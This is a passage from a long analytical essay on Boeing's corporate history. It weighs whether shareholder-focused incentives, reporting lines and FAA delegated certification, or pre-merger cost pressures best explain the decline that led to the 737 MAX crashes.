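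According to Hart-Smith's paper, the Wichita plant shipped fuselages for older 737 models to the Seattle area in three sections, which never lined up properly. For the next generation, Boeing made Wichita responsible for completing the whole fuselage, and the plant's design changed so that the sections could be adjusted to fit. Hart-Smith recommended this as an example to follow. It was easier to arrange while Boeing owned both the plant that built the fuselages and the one that received them.

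But his own test partly supports the sale. He approved of outsourcing where an independent supplier could keep expensive machines busy by serving several customers. Boeing's competitors were unlikely to buy fuselage parts from Boeing, but Spirit later won work from Airbus. The case against the sale rests mainly on the quality problems that followed, and Boeing's 2024 decision to buy the business back suggests that its managers came to accept that case.

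### Dividends, research and buybacks around the merger

If the merger changed Boeing's financial priorities, its accounts should show a break in 1997 or 1998. The figures below come from Boeing's 1998 annual report, which combines the results of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas even for the years before the merger, so they can't show how either company behaved on its own.

| Year | Sales ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Research as share of sales | Dividends ($ billion) |
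|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 35.0 | 2.08 | 5.9% | 0.40 |
| 1995 | 33.0 | 1.67 | 5.1% | 0.43 |
| 1996 | 35.5 | 1.63 | 4.6% | 0.48 |
| 1997 | 45.8 | 1.92 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 1998 | 56.2 | 1.90 | 3.4% | 0.56 |

Research spending fell as a share of sales in every year, including those before the merger. Boeing delivered the first 777 in May 1995, and spending drops once an aircraft is finished. After 1996 the share fell because sales grew faster than research spending, which was higher in dollars in 1998 than in 1995 or 1996. A sharper cut came in the first half of 1999, when Boeing spent $711 million on research and development, 27% less than a year earlier, though several new versions of its airliners had just entered service or were about to.

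Share buybacks changed much more abruptly. A buyback returns cash to the shareholders who sell and tends to raise earnings per share for the rest. Boeing had largely avoided buybacks before the merger, according to Catchpole, while McDonnell Douglas had pursued them enthusiastically. In April 1998 the merged company's board authorized it to buy back about 15% of its stock. Boeing had bought 145.9 million shares by December 2000 (Boeing, 2000), and Condit called repurchases "an excellent way to provide immediate current returns".

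The date fits the view that McDonnell Douglas brought the practice with it, but Condit, who defended it, came from Boeing. Boeing was also already linking employees' pay to its share price before the merger brought in Stonecipher. In 1996 it set up its ShareValue Trust, which held company stock and was to pay employees part of any gain in the stock's value. Stock option grants fell after the merger, from 6.7 million at the two companies combined in 1996 to 6.3 million in 1997 and 3.8 million in 1998.

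### Buybacks and pay before the crashes

The economists William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç made the most detailed case, in The American Prospect, that payments to shareholders and executives contributed to the MAX crashes. They count $11.0 billion in buybacks from 2004 to 2008. Boeing bought back 42.1 million shares in 2008, a year when a strike stopped airliner production for nearly 60 days. It suspended buybacks in 2009, during the financial crisis, and resumed them in 2013.

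An analysis credited to Common Dreams (2024) gives the number of shares bought and the amount spent each year from then on. The average price in the last column is the amount spent divided by the number of shares.

| Year | Shares bought (million) | Amount spent ($ billion) | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25.4 | 2.8 | $110 |
| 2014 | 46.6 | 6.0 | $129 |
| 2015 | 46.7 | 6.8 | $146 |
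| 2016 | 55.1 | 7.0 | $127 |
| 2017 | 46.1 | 9.2 | $200 |
| 2018 | 26.1 | 9.0 | $345 |
| 2019 | 6.9 | 2.7 | $391 |

Lazonick and Sakinç calculate that from the start of 2013 to March 2019, Boeing spent the equivalent of 104% of its profits on buybacks and another 42% on dividends. It could pay out more than it earned partly because airlines were making advance payments on the MAX. Boeing reported that its dividends rose from $2.8 billion in 2016 to $3.4 billion in 2017.

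Catchpole reports that Boeing spent $43.4 billion on buybacks over six years, but only $15.7 billion on research and development for commercial aircraft. In 2017, Boeing's additions to property, plant and equipment fell by a third, from $2.6 billion to $1.7 billion, while buybacks rose by $2.2 billion (Boeing, 2018).

Boeing kept returning cash to shareholders after the first crash. In December 2018, less than two months later, the board raised the dividend by 20% and authorized a further $20 billion in buybacks, which the company expected to make over the next 24 months (Boeing, 2018). Boeing spent $2.3 billion on its own shares in the first quarter of 2019, all before mid-March (Boeing, 2019). In April it announced that it had suspended purchases.

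The analysis credited to Common Dreams defends buybacks as an investment like any other. Boeing paid an average of about $172 a share from 2013 to 2019, and the shares traded at around $208 in April 2023, so overall it appeared to have made a paper profit. The yearly prices make this defence less convincing. Boeing spent the most in 2017 and 2018, when its shares were becoming expensive, and the shares it bought in 2018 had lost about 40% of their value by April 2023.

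Executives had a personal interest in the share price. Muilenburg took home $95.9 million from 2015 to 2018, according to Lazonick and Sakinç, although his salary never exceeded $1.7 million a year. Gains on stock options and stock awards made up 51% of the total, and bonuses made up another 34%. The bonuses depended on profitability until 2016 and on a more complicated set of financial measures in 2017 and 2018. McNerney received $242.5 million from 2005 to 2015, 39% of it from stock and 35% from profit-based pay.

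Beginning in 2014, Boeing tied a significant part of its top executives' long-term pay to total shareholder return, meaning share-price gains plus dividends, compared with 24 other companies. Buybacks more than doubled that year, as would be expected if executives were responding to the incentive. But Boeing had already resumed buybacks in 2013, and its profits and MAX orders were also growing, so the new pay formula can't explain the whole increase.

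### Would the money have gone into a new aircraft?

Lazonick and Sakinç argue that Boeing could have afforded to replace the 737 instead of fitting new engines to a design from the 1960s. They use an estimate that a completely new aircraft would have cost $7 billion more than the MAX, and Boeing spent about that much on buybacks in an average year after 2013. They leave open whether management gave up the new aircraft to support the share price.

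The dates weaken their comparison. Boeing chose the MAX in August 2011, when it was not buying back shares, and money spent after 2013 could not have paid for a different choice in 2011. The earlier $11.0 billion is more relevant, because Boeing had been studying a replacement for the 737 since 2005. But it was also developing the 787 in those years, and it probably did not have enough engineers for two new airliners at once.

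The 787 is a better link between Boeing's incentives and the MAX. Scott Hamilton, an aviation consultant, told Catchpole that the 787's problems forced Boeing's decision to build the MAX in 2011. If Boeing outsourced the 787 as it did to save money and hold fewer assets, and the resulting overruns used up the money and people needed for a new small airliner, then its financial targets helped produce the MAX, even without buybacks in 2011. Airbus's success with a re-engined competitor also pushed Boeing towards the MAX, and would have done so even if the 787 programme had been healthy.

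The buybacks after 2013 are more relevant to a mid-sized airliner between the 737 and the 787, which Boeing considered for years but never launched. In 2016 Boeing's leaders promised to return to shareholders all free cash flow, which is the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment. Hamilton said that keeping half of it would have paid for "an entire airplane program". Half of the free cash flow for 2016 and 2017 was about $9.7 billion, which would have covered the 787's original development budget but not its final development cost.

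Even so, Boeing might not have spent spare cash on a new aircraft. In 2016, Muilenburg pledged to double Boeing's profit margins to the mid-teens, and early production of a new airliner tends to lower margins. Ken Herbert, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, said Wall Street did not want to hear about completely new aircraft. If Boeing had banned buybacks but kept the margin target, its managers might have repaid debt or raised dividends further.

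A new aircraft would not necessarily have been safe either. It would not have had the MAX's reason for needing MCAS, but the same executives would have developed it under the same financial targets. The 787 was a completely new design, and regulators grounded it for about three months in 2013 after battery fires on two aircraft.

### Evidence from other companies

Researchers can't separate the effect of financial targets from everything else that happened to a company by studying that company alone. Studies of many companies come closer to isolating that effect, although most deal with injuries and recalls rather than aircraft.

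Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), compared injury records from American workplaces with their owners' financial results. Managers care a great deal about meeting stock analysts' earnings forecasts, so a company that barely meets them has probably strained to do so. Injury rates were roughly 5 to 15% higher in years when a company barely met the forecast than in other years. About one employee in 24 was hurt or fell ill through work in those years, compared with one in 27 otherwise. Workloads also rose and discretionary spending fell, which suggests how the pressure to meet forecasts affected workers' safety.

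The effect was weaker in companies with a stronger union presence and in those that did more business with the government. Boeing had both, so the average result may overstate the effect of earnings pressure there. Rushed work also causes injuries quickly, whereas a fault in an aircraft's design may stay hidden for years.

In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied executive pay at companies whose products the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. They found that companies paying their chief executives more in stock options were more likely to recall products, and recalled more of them. Options encourage risk because their holder gains when the share price rises but can lose no more than the options themselves when it falls.

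This result only partly supports the view that anyone would respond to the same incentives in the same way, because the link between options and recalls was weaker for founders and for longer-serving chief executives. Neither study assigned pay or targets at random, so companies that choose aggressive incentives may differ in other ways that make them less safe.

### What the view predicts

If incentives changed first, Boeing's decisions should have followed its financial targets regardless of who was in charge. The share buybacks fit this view well. They began under Condit, continued under Stonecipher and McNerney, and peaked under Muilenburg. The long pause coincided with a financial crisis and the losses on the 787, not with a change of chief executive. The sale of the Wichita plant also fits, since Mulally, a career Boeing employee, presided over it, while Hart-Smith, who came from Douglas,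 attacked the reasoning behind such sales.

If incentives changed first, the record of the MAX should show that engineers objected at least some of the time, and that the managers who overruled them had pay or positions that depended on the result. Conduct should also improve fairly soon after the company changes what it pays for, and Boeing did adopt a new bonus formula after 2024.

Lazonick doesn't separate incentives from beliefs. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Business Insider Quotes and Cites Lazonick's INET-Funded Research on Boeing's Stock Buybacks*, he says that maximizing shareholder value is "so ingrained in their thinking" that executives don't understand the problem, and that it is built into the structure of their companies. A board that thinks this way may replace one financial target with another and see little change.

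## The view that structure decided: reporting lines and delegated certification

Some accounts of Boeing start with who could overrule whom, because a bonus for meeting a schedule does little harm if the manager who earns it can't overrule an engineer. They say that engineers answered to managers responsible for cost and delivery dates, and that the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA no longer dealt with the agency directly. On this view, Boeing could have made the same mistakes even if its engineers cared about safety as much as their predecessors had.

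### Hopkins's theory

In *Organising for Safety* (2019), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes the general argument that structure determines an organization's culture "to a large extent" (first page, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog, *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). When a company leaves safety to its separate business units, each unit's managers also answer for its output and profit, which tend to come first. Hopkins thinks companies do better when they control risk centrally. His cases come from the petroleum and mining industries and the Australian Air Force, and he also draws on banking scandals.

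Hopkins explained the mechanism in a talk, *The use and abuse of culture* (2018). Investigators of a train crash at Glenbrook, in New South Wales, had partly blamed a culture of punctuality, because the driver was speeding to make up time. Hopkins asked what kept that culture going. Supervisors questioned drivers who arrived late, sometimes sent them to a more senior manager, and in extreme cases fined them or suspended them for a day. Other staff compiled punctuality figures for top management twice a day. In his account, the railway had no comparable system for noticing that a train was going too fast.

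His other main example is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. A few months earlier, BP had run workshops that taught employees to notice and report early signs of danger. The employees became good at it, but BP had provided no extra resources for dealing with the reports, and they soon lost faith in the programme.

The Texas City refinery is better evidence for a theory about authority than the railway is. Fines and hostile questions are incentives, so the railway mostly shows that people respond to penalties. At Texas City, employees already had the attitude BP wanted, but it made little difference because nobody had both the responsibility and the means to act on their reports. Both cases come from the aftermath of accidents, though, so they can't show how often good intentions fail this way.

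Hopkins also makes his thesis easier to defend by defining culture as what a group does. If culture is behaviour, and structure includes whatever managers use to control behaviour, it's hardly surprising that structure produces culture. The claim is more interesting when culture includes beliefs, and he supports that version with the example of seat belts. Many drivers thought belts unnecessary, but they began wearing them when they faced fines, and eventually felt unsafe without them.

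### Whom Boeing's engineers answered to

Before the 2019 reforms, Boeing's engineers reported within separate business units, as the company confirmed to FlightGlobal. The top engineers on an aircraft reported first to the business leaders for that model and second to the company's chief engineer. An engineer who found a problem that might delay the aircraft therefore had to take it to people whose job was to deliver it on time.

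Michael Teal was both chief project engineer and deputy program manager of the 737 MAX, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

A chief project engineer could do a good deal to stop a bad design because he could refuse to approve it. But a refusal that added expense or delay would have put him in conflict with the program manager and, in Teal's case, with half of his own duties. The company's chief engineer was more independent, but he was only the engineers' second boss. He had to hear about a problem before he could act on it, and he probably couldn't halt a program without persuading its leaders or the chief executive.

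News of problems did not reliably reach senior management. In August 2019, a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing aims to strengthen engineering oversight after panel review* (2019), said that Muilenburg had begun receiving weekly reports of potential safety issues that rank-and-file engineers had discussed. The next month, Boeing's board recommended that all engineers report to the chief engineer, and that he report to the chief executive and concentrate on engineering (Boeing, 2019).

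The old arrangement had advantages. A manager who controls both the engineers and the schedule can settle conflicts between them quickly, and engineers who belong to a programme know its aircraft well. But an engineer who loses an argument has no obvious way to appeal.

### From individual delegates to a company unit

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than fifty years. Under the older system, it appointed individuals, the designated engineering representatives whose absence held up deliveries during the 2000 strike. Some worked for manufacturers, and others were consultants with several clients. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised the work.

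Even under the older system, the representatives Boeing employed had a conflict of interest, but their authority came from the FAA, which could take it away. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the older one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for not deciding as the FAA would.

He may have overestimated the danger, because the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA very rarely removed a delegate and took a long time when it did. In one case, the FAA became concerned about a delegate's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001.

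The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and took four years to put it fully into effect. The new rules combined several kinds of delegation, opened them to more companies and allowed those companies to do more of the work. Boeing received its ODA in 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Boeing's authorization covers aircraft design and production, as well as major repairs and alterations.

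Under an ODA, the FAA authorizes the company, and the company appoints employees to act for the FAA. By 2019, Boeing had about 1,500 of these unit members, then called authorized representatives. They reported to business and program managers, and a vice president of the airliner division headed the unit.

The FAA wanted to save its specialists time, partly by reducing questions from Boeing's delegates. Managers and advisers at Boeing now stood between the two groups. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the MAX. The panel found that unit members could contact the FAA's Boeing office only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance. They had no similar way to tell an FAA engineer that a design worried them.

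### How a finding reached the FAA

Before an aircraft design is certified, the manufacturer must show that it complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. Delegation lets a Boeing employee make that finding on the agency's behalf.

The process began with a certification plan, which listed the documents and tests that Boeing would use to show compliance. The FAA's Boeing office decided which items to judge itself and which to delegate. When Boeing's engineers finished a delegated item, a unit member examined it and, if satisfied, signed FAA Form 8100-9. In one letter, included in a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing record (2020), the FAA asked Boeing to send the signed forms and an "informational copy" of the documents after the unit members had approved them. The FAA was then supposed to review the delegated work, concentrating on the riskiest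 parts, before it approved the aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate.

The FAA could delegate more tasks as a project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The ODA was meant for well-understood or low-risk designs, with the FAA keeping new and safety-critical ones. But on the MAX, the FAA also handed over some safety documents it had first kept, including documents about MCAS.

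Boeing could appeal FAA rejections. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected two documents about lightning protection on the 787. Boeing appealed on 25 February and met the FAA two days later. On 1 March the office accepted Boeing's position and closed the matter. It said that Boeing's reading of the agreed method was reasonable and that both sides had used the method since the 787's original certification. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, however, listed lightning protection on the 787 among the cases in which it said senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts.

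Manufacturers need some way to challenge a regulator's mistakes, and Boeing could take a disagreement to the FAA within days. A unit member who disagreed with Boeing had no such procedure. Unit members also weren't required to report their doubts to the FAA. During the MAX's development, several raised concerns with colleagues at Boeing, who explained the concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them.

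The FAA already knew the arrangement could go wrong. Its *Settlement Agreement* with Boeing (FAA, 2015) resolved 13 enforcement cases. Investigators had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. In the settlement, Boeing promised that the top two officials in its ODA "will not advocate" for the company. That dealt with the conflict of interest at the top but left the other delegates under Boeing's managers.

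### The 2016 survey of delegates

In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA about undue pressure. More than 520 responded, which would be about a third of the unit if it was roughly as large then as in 2019. The figures below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which received the results from a whistleblower.

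| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Perceived undue pressure | 39% |
| Perceived it in more than one situation | 80% of that 39% |
| Feared consequences if they reported it | 29% |
| Understood how to report it | 97% |

About 200 people had therefore perceived undue pressure, about 160 of them more than once. Reports of the survey sometimes confuse the figures. Business Insider, for example, gave 29% as the share of engineers who had felt pressure to certify their own systems. The committee is also inconsistent about what the 39% reported. It writes in some places that they "experienced" undue pressure and in others that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim.

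Muilenburg emphasized the 97% when he testified to Congress in October 2019. But employees can know how to report a manager and still fear retaliation. Boeing set these employees' pay and supervised their work, so the fear was reasonable even if nobody had threatened them. John Hamilton, the airliner division's chief engineer, testified that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat delegates, and that the FAA had audited the company's response to complaints. More than 80% of respondents were confident that procedures existed to deal with excessive pressure.

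Survey respondents blamed high workloads, tight schedules, and their dual role as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's delegates. Only the dual role is clearly structural. The survey covered a range of airliners, as Bloomberg reported in *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, so it doesn't show how much pressure there was on the MAX in particular. It also doesn't show that the ODA made things worse, because there is no comparable survey of the individual representatives who came before it.

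That Boeing's delegates called the pressure undue counts against the idea that they had simply absorbed their managers' priorities. People who believed that schedules should come first would have been less likely to describe it that way. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, similarly interprets silence among hospital staff as evidence about the system they work in rather than their character.

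### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that aviation authorities around the world use it, and that manufacturers' engineers know their own products better than a regulator can. The FAA also lacks the people to do the work itself. In 2019 its Boeing office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. The Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 42 employees and 23 engineers. Boeing's unit had more than 60 members for each FAA engineer. Some of the FAA's technical staff were new and inexperienced, so taking decisions back from Boeing could have left those decisions to people who understood the aircraft less well.

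Flying also became much safer while delegation grew. In August 2018 the FAA announced that passenger deaths per 100 million passengers in the United States had fallen by 95% in twenty years. One passenger died on U.S. airlines from 2010 to 2018, a period in which they operated more than 10 million flights a year.

This record is good evidence that delegation is compatible with safe flying. It is weaker evidence for Boeing's ODA, because many of those flights used designs that the FAA had certified before 2009. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The FAA certified the 787 and the MAX after Boeing received its ODA, and later grounded both. But delegation only partly explains those groundings. The FAA itself had set nine special conditions for the 787's lithium batteries in 2007, two years before the ODA, and the batteries still caught fire.

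Critics of the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) system object that delegates lost their direct relationship with the FAA. They can hold this view without opposing delegation itself, which the older system also relied on. The FAA could restore that relationship without hiring 1,500 engineers, although it would need enough people to answer delegates' calls.

Other manufacturers worked under similar rules, which is a harder problem for this view. In 2018 four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the ODA were enough to cause the MAX's failures, one would expect similar failures elsewhere, but the House committee investigated only Boeing's. The review panel did notice that the FAA had let Boeing's own delegates accept many of the MAX's certification plans, which didn't appear to be common practice with other companies.

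### Who chose the structure

The defence of the culture view is that somebody with beliefs had to choose Boeing's new rules. The same argument applies to the company's reporting lines. If this is right, structure is only how beliefs take effect.

Hopkins acknowledges that structures reflect the priorities of top leaders, and that those priorities may in turn depend on regulators, public opinion, shareholders or the market. For example, railway managers measured punctuality closely because politicians and the public demanded it.

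Even so, a structure affects people who had no part in choosing it and may not share the beliefs behind it. A unit member in 2016 had to work through Boeing's managers whatever he thought of them, and would have had to even if every executive who set up the arrangement had retired.

The ODA is also a poor example of McDonnell Douglas beliefs taking effect, because the FAA created it. The agency published the rule in October 2005, seven months after Stonecipher left Boeing. A Boeing ODA official did co-chair a 2012 committee whose recommendations led the FAA to work on expanding the programme, but any large manufacturer might have lobbied in this way, with or without a merger.

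Boeing's internal reporting lines are harder to date. If engineers already answered to program managers when Boeing developed the 777, that arrangement can explain how a safety concern might be overruled, but not why Boeing's decisions got worse. The arrangement could still have become more dangerous after the merger if program managers kept the same authority over engineers but came under more financial pressure.

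### What should follow if structure decided

The clearest prediction of this view is that Boeing's staff could keep their values and still lose their say in decisions. The record of the MAX should show engineers and unit members who recognized a danger and described it accurately to colleagues, but whose concern went no further. Surveys should show employees who still cared about good engineering but felt less able to influence what the company did.

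On this view, conduct should also change quickly once authority changes, before a new generation of employees arrives. Hopkins calls it "nonsense" that a large company needs five to seven years to change its culture. He describes a Korean shipyard that was building a vessel for Shell. If a worker died, the contract required the dismissal of the senior manager responsible for that area. He says safety behaviour in the yard changed immediately after the first such dismissal. He gives no figures, and the contract rule is as much an incentive as a structure.

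A slow recovery at Boeing after 2019 would count against this view only if the reforms had moved the authority, and they may not have moved all of it. In 2024 the FAA's expert panel found that Boeing's new arrangement protected unit members better, but that the company could still retaliate against them through salaries and furlough rankings.

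## The view that the merger explains little

Some people who follow Boeing think the merger gets too much of the blame. In their account, airlines were already demanding cheaper aircraft in the 1980s, Airbus was offering them, and Boeing's leaders spent the next ten years trying to make the company more cost-conscious. They conclude that the change started before the merger in August 1997 and would have continued without it.

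*If Boeing Had Taken a Different Path*, a 2019 post on the aviation blog Cranky Flier, says that Boeing's problems "pre-date the merger", but its example is the 787, which Boeing launched six years after the merger. What Boeing did in the 1980s and 1990s is better evidence for this claim.

### Airlines began to press on price

The US government stopped controlling airline fares in 1978. Before that, as Time explained in 1998, an airline could pass the whole cost of an expensive aircraft on to its passengers. Afterwards airlines had to compete on fares, and they bargained much harder with manufacturers.

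Fortune's *BOEING BATTLES TO STAY ON TOP* (1987) reports that American Airlines had just persuaded Boeing and Airbus to lease it $2.4 billion worth of aircraft instead of selling them, and that it could return some at 30 days' notice. One analyst estimated that the world needed about 500 new jets a year, while Boeing, Airbus and McDonnell Douglas were building about 700. Boeing had held nearly 70% of the market in 1981. In the first half of 1987 it won 50% of orders and Airbus more than 35%. Boeing cut its prices to compete, and its profits fell.

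By the mid-1990s Boeing was also competing with old aircraft. Taylor (1995), in *Boeing*, reported that the cost of an airliner had risen 47% per seat since 1960, after inflation, while airlines' revenue per seat had fallen by half. In 1994 Northwest Airlines turned down 40 new 737s at about $50 million each and instead refurbished 40 of its 26-year-old DC-9s for about $5 million each.

Greenberg and colleagues, academics who studied Boeing's workforce, date the change in its culture to the late 1980s. NW Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011) quotes them as saying that the industry knew Boeing as "an engineers' company" until then. They severely criticize what happened after the merger, so they had no obvious motive to date the change ten years before it. But they began their surveys in 1996, and their date is based on Boeing's reputation rather than their own measurements.

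### Cost cutting under Shrontz and Condit

Frank Shrontz, a lawyer with a business degree, was Boeing's chief executive from 1986 to April 1996. According to The Seattle Times' *The Shrontz Years* (1996), he brought "business and legal discipline" to a company run by engineers. William Allen, who had led Boeing earlier, when it developed the 707 and the 747, was also a lawyer.

In 1987 Shrontz was trying to cut operating and procurement costs by about 5% a year for five years. Boeing's employees were used to praise for their efficiency, and Fortune called the campaign "something of a corporate culture shock". One manager collected a month's worth of scrapped parts and paperwork, had three dump trucks tip it onto the factory floor, and gave a speech beside the heap about pride in the job.

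*Design and Implementation of a Process for a Large-Scale System Change* (Gissing, 1991), a chapter in a National Academies volume, describes another effort from these years, at a single new sheet-metal plant that Boeing approved in 1988 at a cost of $235 million. The old plant employed 2,600 people, and Boeing wanted to run the new one with about 45% fewer. It planned to retrain the workers the new plant wouldn't need for other jobs rather than lay anyone off. Both unions helped with the planning, and 250 employees spent three days at the machinists' union hall proposing how the plant should work.

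Boeing also sent people to Japan to learn how manufacturers there avoided waste. About 100 of its top leaders went on study trips in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Boeing* (2024) on The Lean Thinker, a blog about production methods. More than 1,500 executives, managers and factory workers followed between 1993 and 1998, so this programme began four years before the merger and continued through it.

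The targets became more ambitious when Condit became president. In March 1993 he and Shrontz told 600 managers to halve the time from order to delivery within three years, and then to halve it again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Expects to Cut Delivery Times* (1993). Boeing was cutting 28,000 jobs at the time. By January 1994 it also aimed to cut operating costs 25% by 1998, The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Bosses Prepare Company for Change* reported.

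That year, Condit wrote in an internal magazine that Boeing had matured and begun to die. His remedy, quoted in The Systems Thinker's *Balancing in a Corporate Storm*, was to "dismantle the bureaucracy" and remake the whole company before a crisis forced it to. Shrontz also told The Seattle Times in 1996 that he wished he had "started cultural change earlier".

Most of this was about running factories better, and an engineer could support it without thinking that shareholders came first. The sheet-metal plant was an attempt to save money by giving workers more say, which is far from the management style critics associate with McDonnell Douglas. The programmes show that Boeing's leaders wanted a different culture years before Stonecipher arrived, though not necessarily the one he wanted.

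Shrontz's pay is closer to what the critics mean. In 1993 the board gave him special options to buy 200,000 shares at $40.56 each, as an incentive to raise the share price. By April 1996 the price had roughly doubled, and the options were worth more than $8 million.

### The production breakdown of 1997

Boeing's factories depended on a record-keeping system from the Second World War. To track which parts went into which aircraft, employees wrote a customer's identification number by hand on the drawing of every part. In Taylor's example, changing a cockpit lever from aluminium to titanium took 200 hours of design work and another 480 hours of renumbering drawings.

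In 1994 Ron Woodard, the head of the airliner division, began to replace this system. He also wanted 67% of the market and offered airlines deep discounts to get it. Useem writes that Woodard apparently expected the new system to cut costs by 25% by the time Boeing delivered the aircraft. But the new system was late, and the discounts brought in more orders than the factories could handle.

Boeing was building about 18 airliners a month in 1996. On 21 May 1997, Boeing (1997) announced that it would build 43 a month by the second quarter of 1998. It didn't have enough parts or trained workers. When a part was missing, mechanics skipped the job and came back to it later, often after ripping out finished work. Time reported that jobs done out of order cost five times as much.

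Deliveries began to slip around August 1997. On 3 October, Boeing (1997) said it would stop the 747 line for 20 working days and keep new-model 737s out of final assembly for 25 days. FlightGlobal put the cost for 1997 at $1.6 billion before tax, with another $1 billion to come in 1998. Boeing lost $696 million in the third quarter. The new 737s also needed more changes than expected to pass flight tests and certification, and Boeing took a further $350 million charge on them in early 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Take $350-Million Earnings Charge*.

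The trouble surfaced in the month of the merger, but Boeing had already made the decisions behind it. Woodard's discounts, the new record-keeping system and the target of 43 aircraft a month all came before the merger took effect on 1 August 1997, while Stonecipher was still running McDonnell Douglas. Condit admitted that speeding up production so quickly "was clearly a decision that had risk".

Much of what critics blame on the merger also came after the production breakdown. Investors were furious in 1998 because Boeing had lost money during a boom, and Woodard lost his job for the same reason. Almost any chief executive would then have demanded tighter control of costs. But the breakdown doesn't explain everything Boeing did next. In 1998 the board authorized the company to buy back 15% of its own stock, which it did not need to do just after running short of parts and trained workers.

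### Boeing's record before the merger

People who blame the merger usually assume that Boeing was careful and candid before it. Two episodes make that harder to believe.

On 12 August 1985 a Japan Air Lines 747 crashed into a mountain north-west of Tokyo, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. The aircraft had struck its tail on the runway seven years earlier, and a Boeing team had repaired the rear pressure bulkhead, the dome that seals the back of the cabin. The repair called for one continuous plate to strengthen a joint, but the team fitted two separate pieces, which left a single row of rivets to carry load meant for two. Cracks grew over thousands of flights until the bulkhead burst. The escaping air blew off much of the tail fin, and the pilots lost all hydraulic power. Boeing acknowledged the faulty repair within a month.

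The second episode began in March 1991, when a United Airlines 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, could not find the cause. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. The board concluded in 1999 that a valve had probably jammed and made the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. It later reached the same conclusion about the 1991 crash.

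During the USAir investigation, Boeing stressed that there was no proof of a rudder malfunction and suggested that a pilot might have pressed the wrong pedal. But its engineers also did much to solve the case. In October 1996 one of them noticed in test data that a jammed valve could reverse the rudder, and Boeing reported this to the FAA and redesigned the valve. So in the mid-1990s Boeing could defend its product against investigators and still let an engineer's finding overturn that defence. The Daily Beast's *Boeing’s Cost-Cutting Addiction Squeezed Every Dollar Out 737 Until Disaster Struck* recounts that after the Lion Air crash Boeing again argued that the pilots should have been able to recover.

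In 1988 Japan Airlines complained that Boeing had delivered aircraft with fire extinguishers facing the wrong way in the cargo hold, and British Airways criticized quality control at Boeing's plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Wins by Taking Risks Its Rivals Won’t* (1988). In 1993 Boeing counted 3.5 million defects in the aircraft it built, or 52 for every seat. Correcting them before delivery cost about $1 billion, in a year when Boeing earned $1.2 billion.

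Counting crashes would make Boeing before the merger look worse than it was. Jets were new when it built the 707, and 19 pilots died in training flights during that aircraft's first three years. The 1985 Japan Airlines crash came from one bad repair, which doesn't show how thousands of other people worked. The same caution applies to the MAX. Anyone who treats its two crashes in 2018 and 2019 as evidence of a bad culture has to explain why the earlier crashes aren't also evidence of one.

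The 777 is the best evidence that Boeing's engineering culture was strong before the merger. It was the first twin-engine airliner that the FAA approved, from the start of service, for routes up to three hours from the nearest airport. Boeing designed it with teams that put engineers alongside factory workers and airline staff. Similar teams had already proved useful in the 1980s. To save time, a metal-strengthening process was applied to only part of each component, but the engineers changed the procedure after factory workers told them that masking the rest took hours.

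The 777 is good evidence that Boeing's leaders had begun to change the company before the merger, and that some of the changes worked. It also weakens the argument that outside pressure explains what went wrong later, because Boeing developed the plane while airlines were losing money, Airbus was gaining and Boeing employees were losing their jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the company announced further job cuts less than a week after it delivered the first 777.

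### Why Boeing re-engined the 737

The influence of competition is clearest in Boeing's decision to build the MAX. In February 2011 McNerney said, "We're gonna do a new airplane". The Air Current, an aviation news service, quotes him as preferring to replace the 737 at the end of the decade. Airbus was already selling the A320neo, a version of its existing single-aisle airliner with new, more efficient engines. The Japan Times (2019) recalled that Airbus took 600 orders for it within days at the Paris air show that June, while Boeing was still undecided.

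Then Boeing nearly lost American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing. Gerard Arpey, American's chief executive, called McNerney to say that a deal with Airbus was coming and that Boeing would have to move fast if it wanted a share, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. In July American ordered 460 aircraft, 260 from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing's board had not yet approved. The board approved it in August, and by September Boeing had commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft, AIN (2011) reported.

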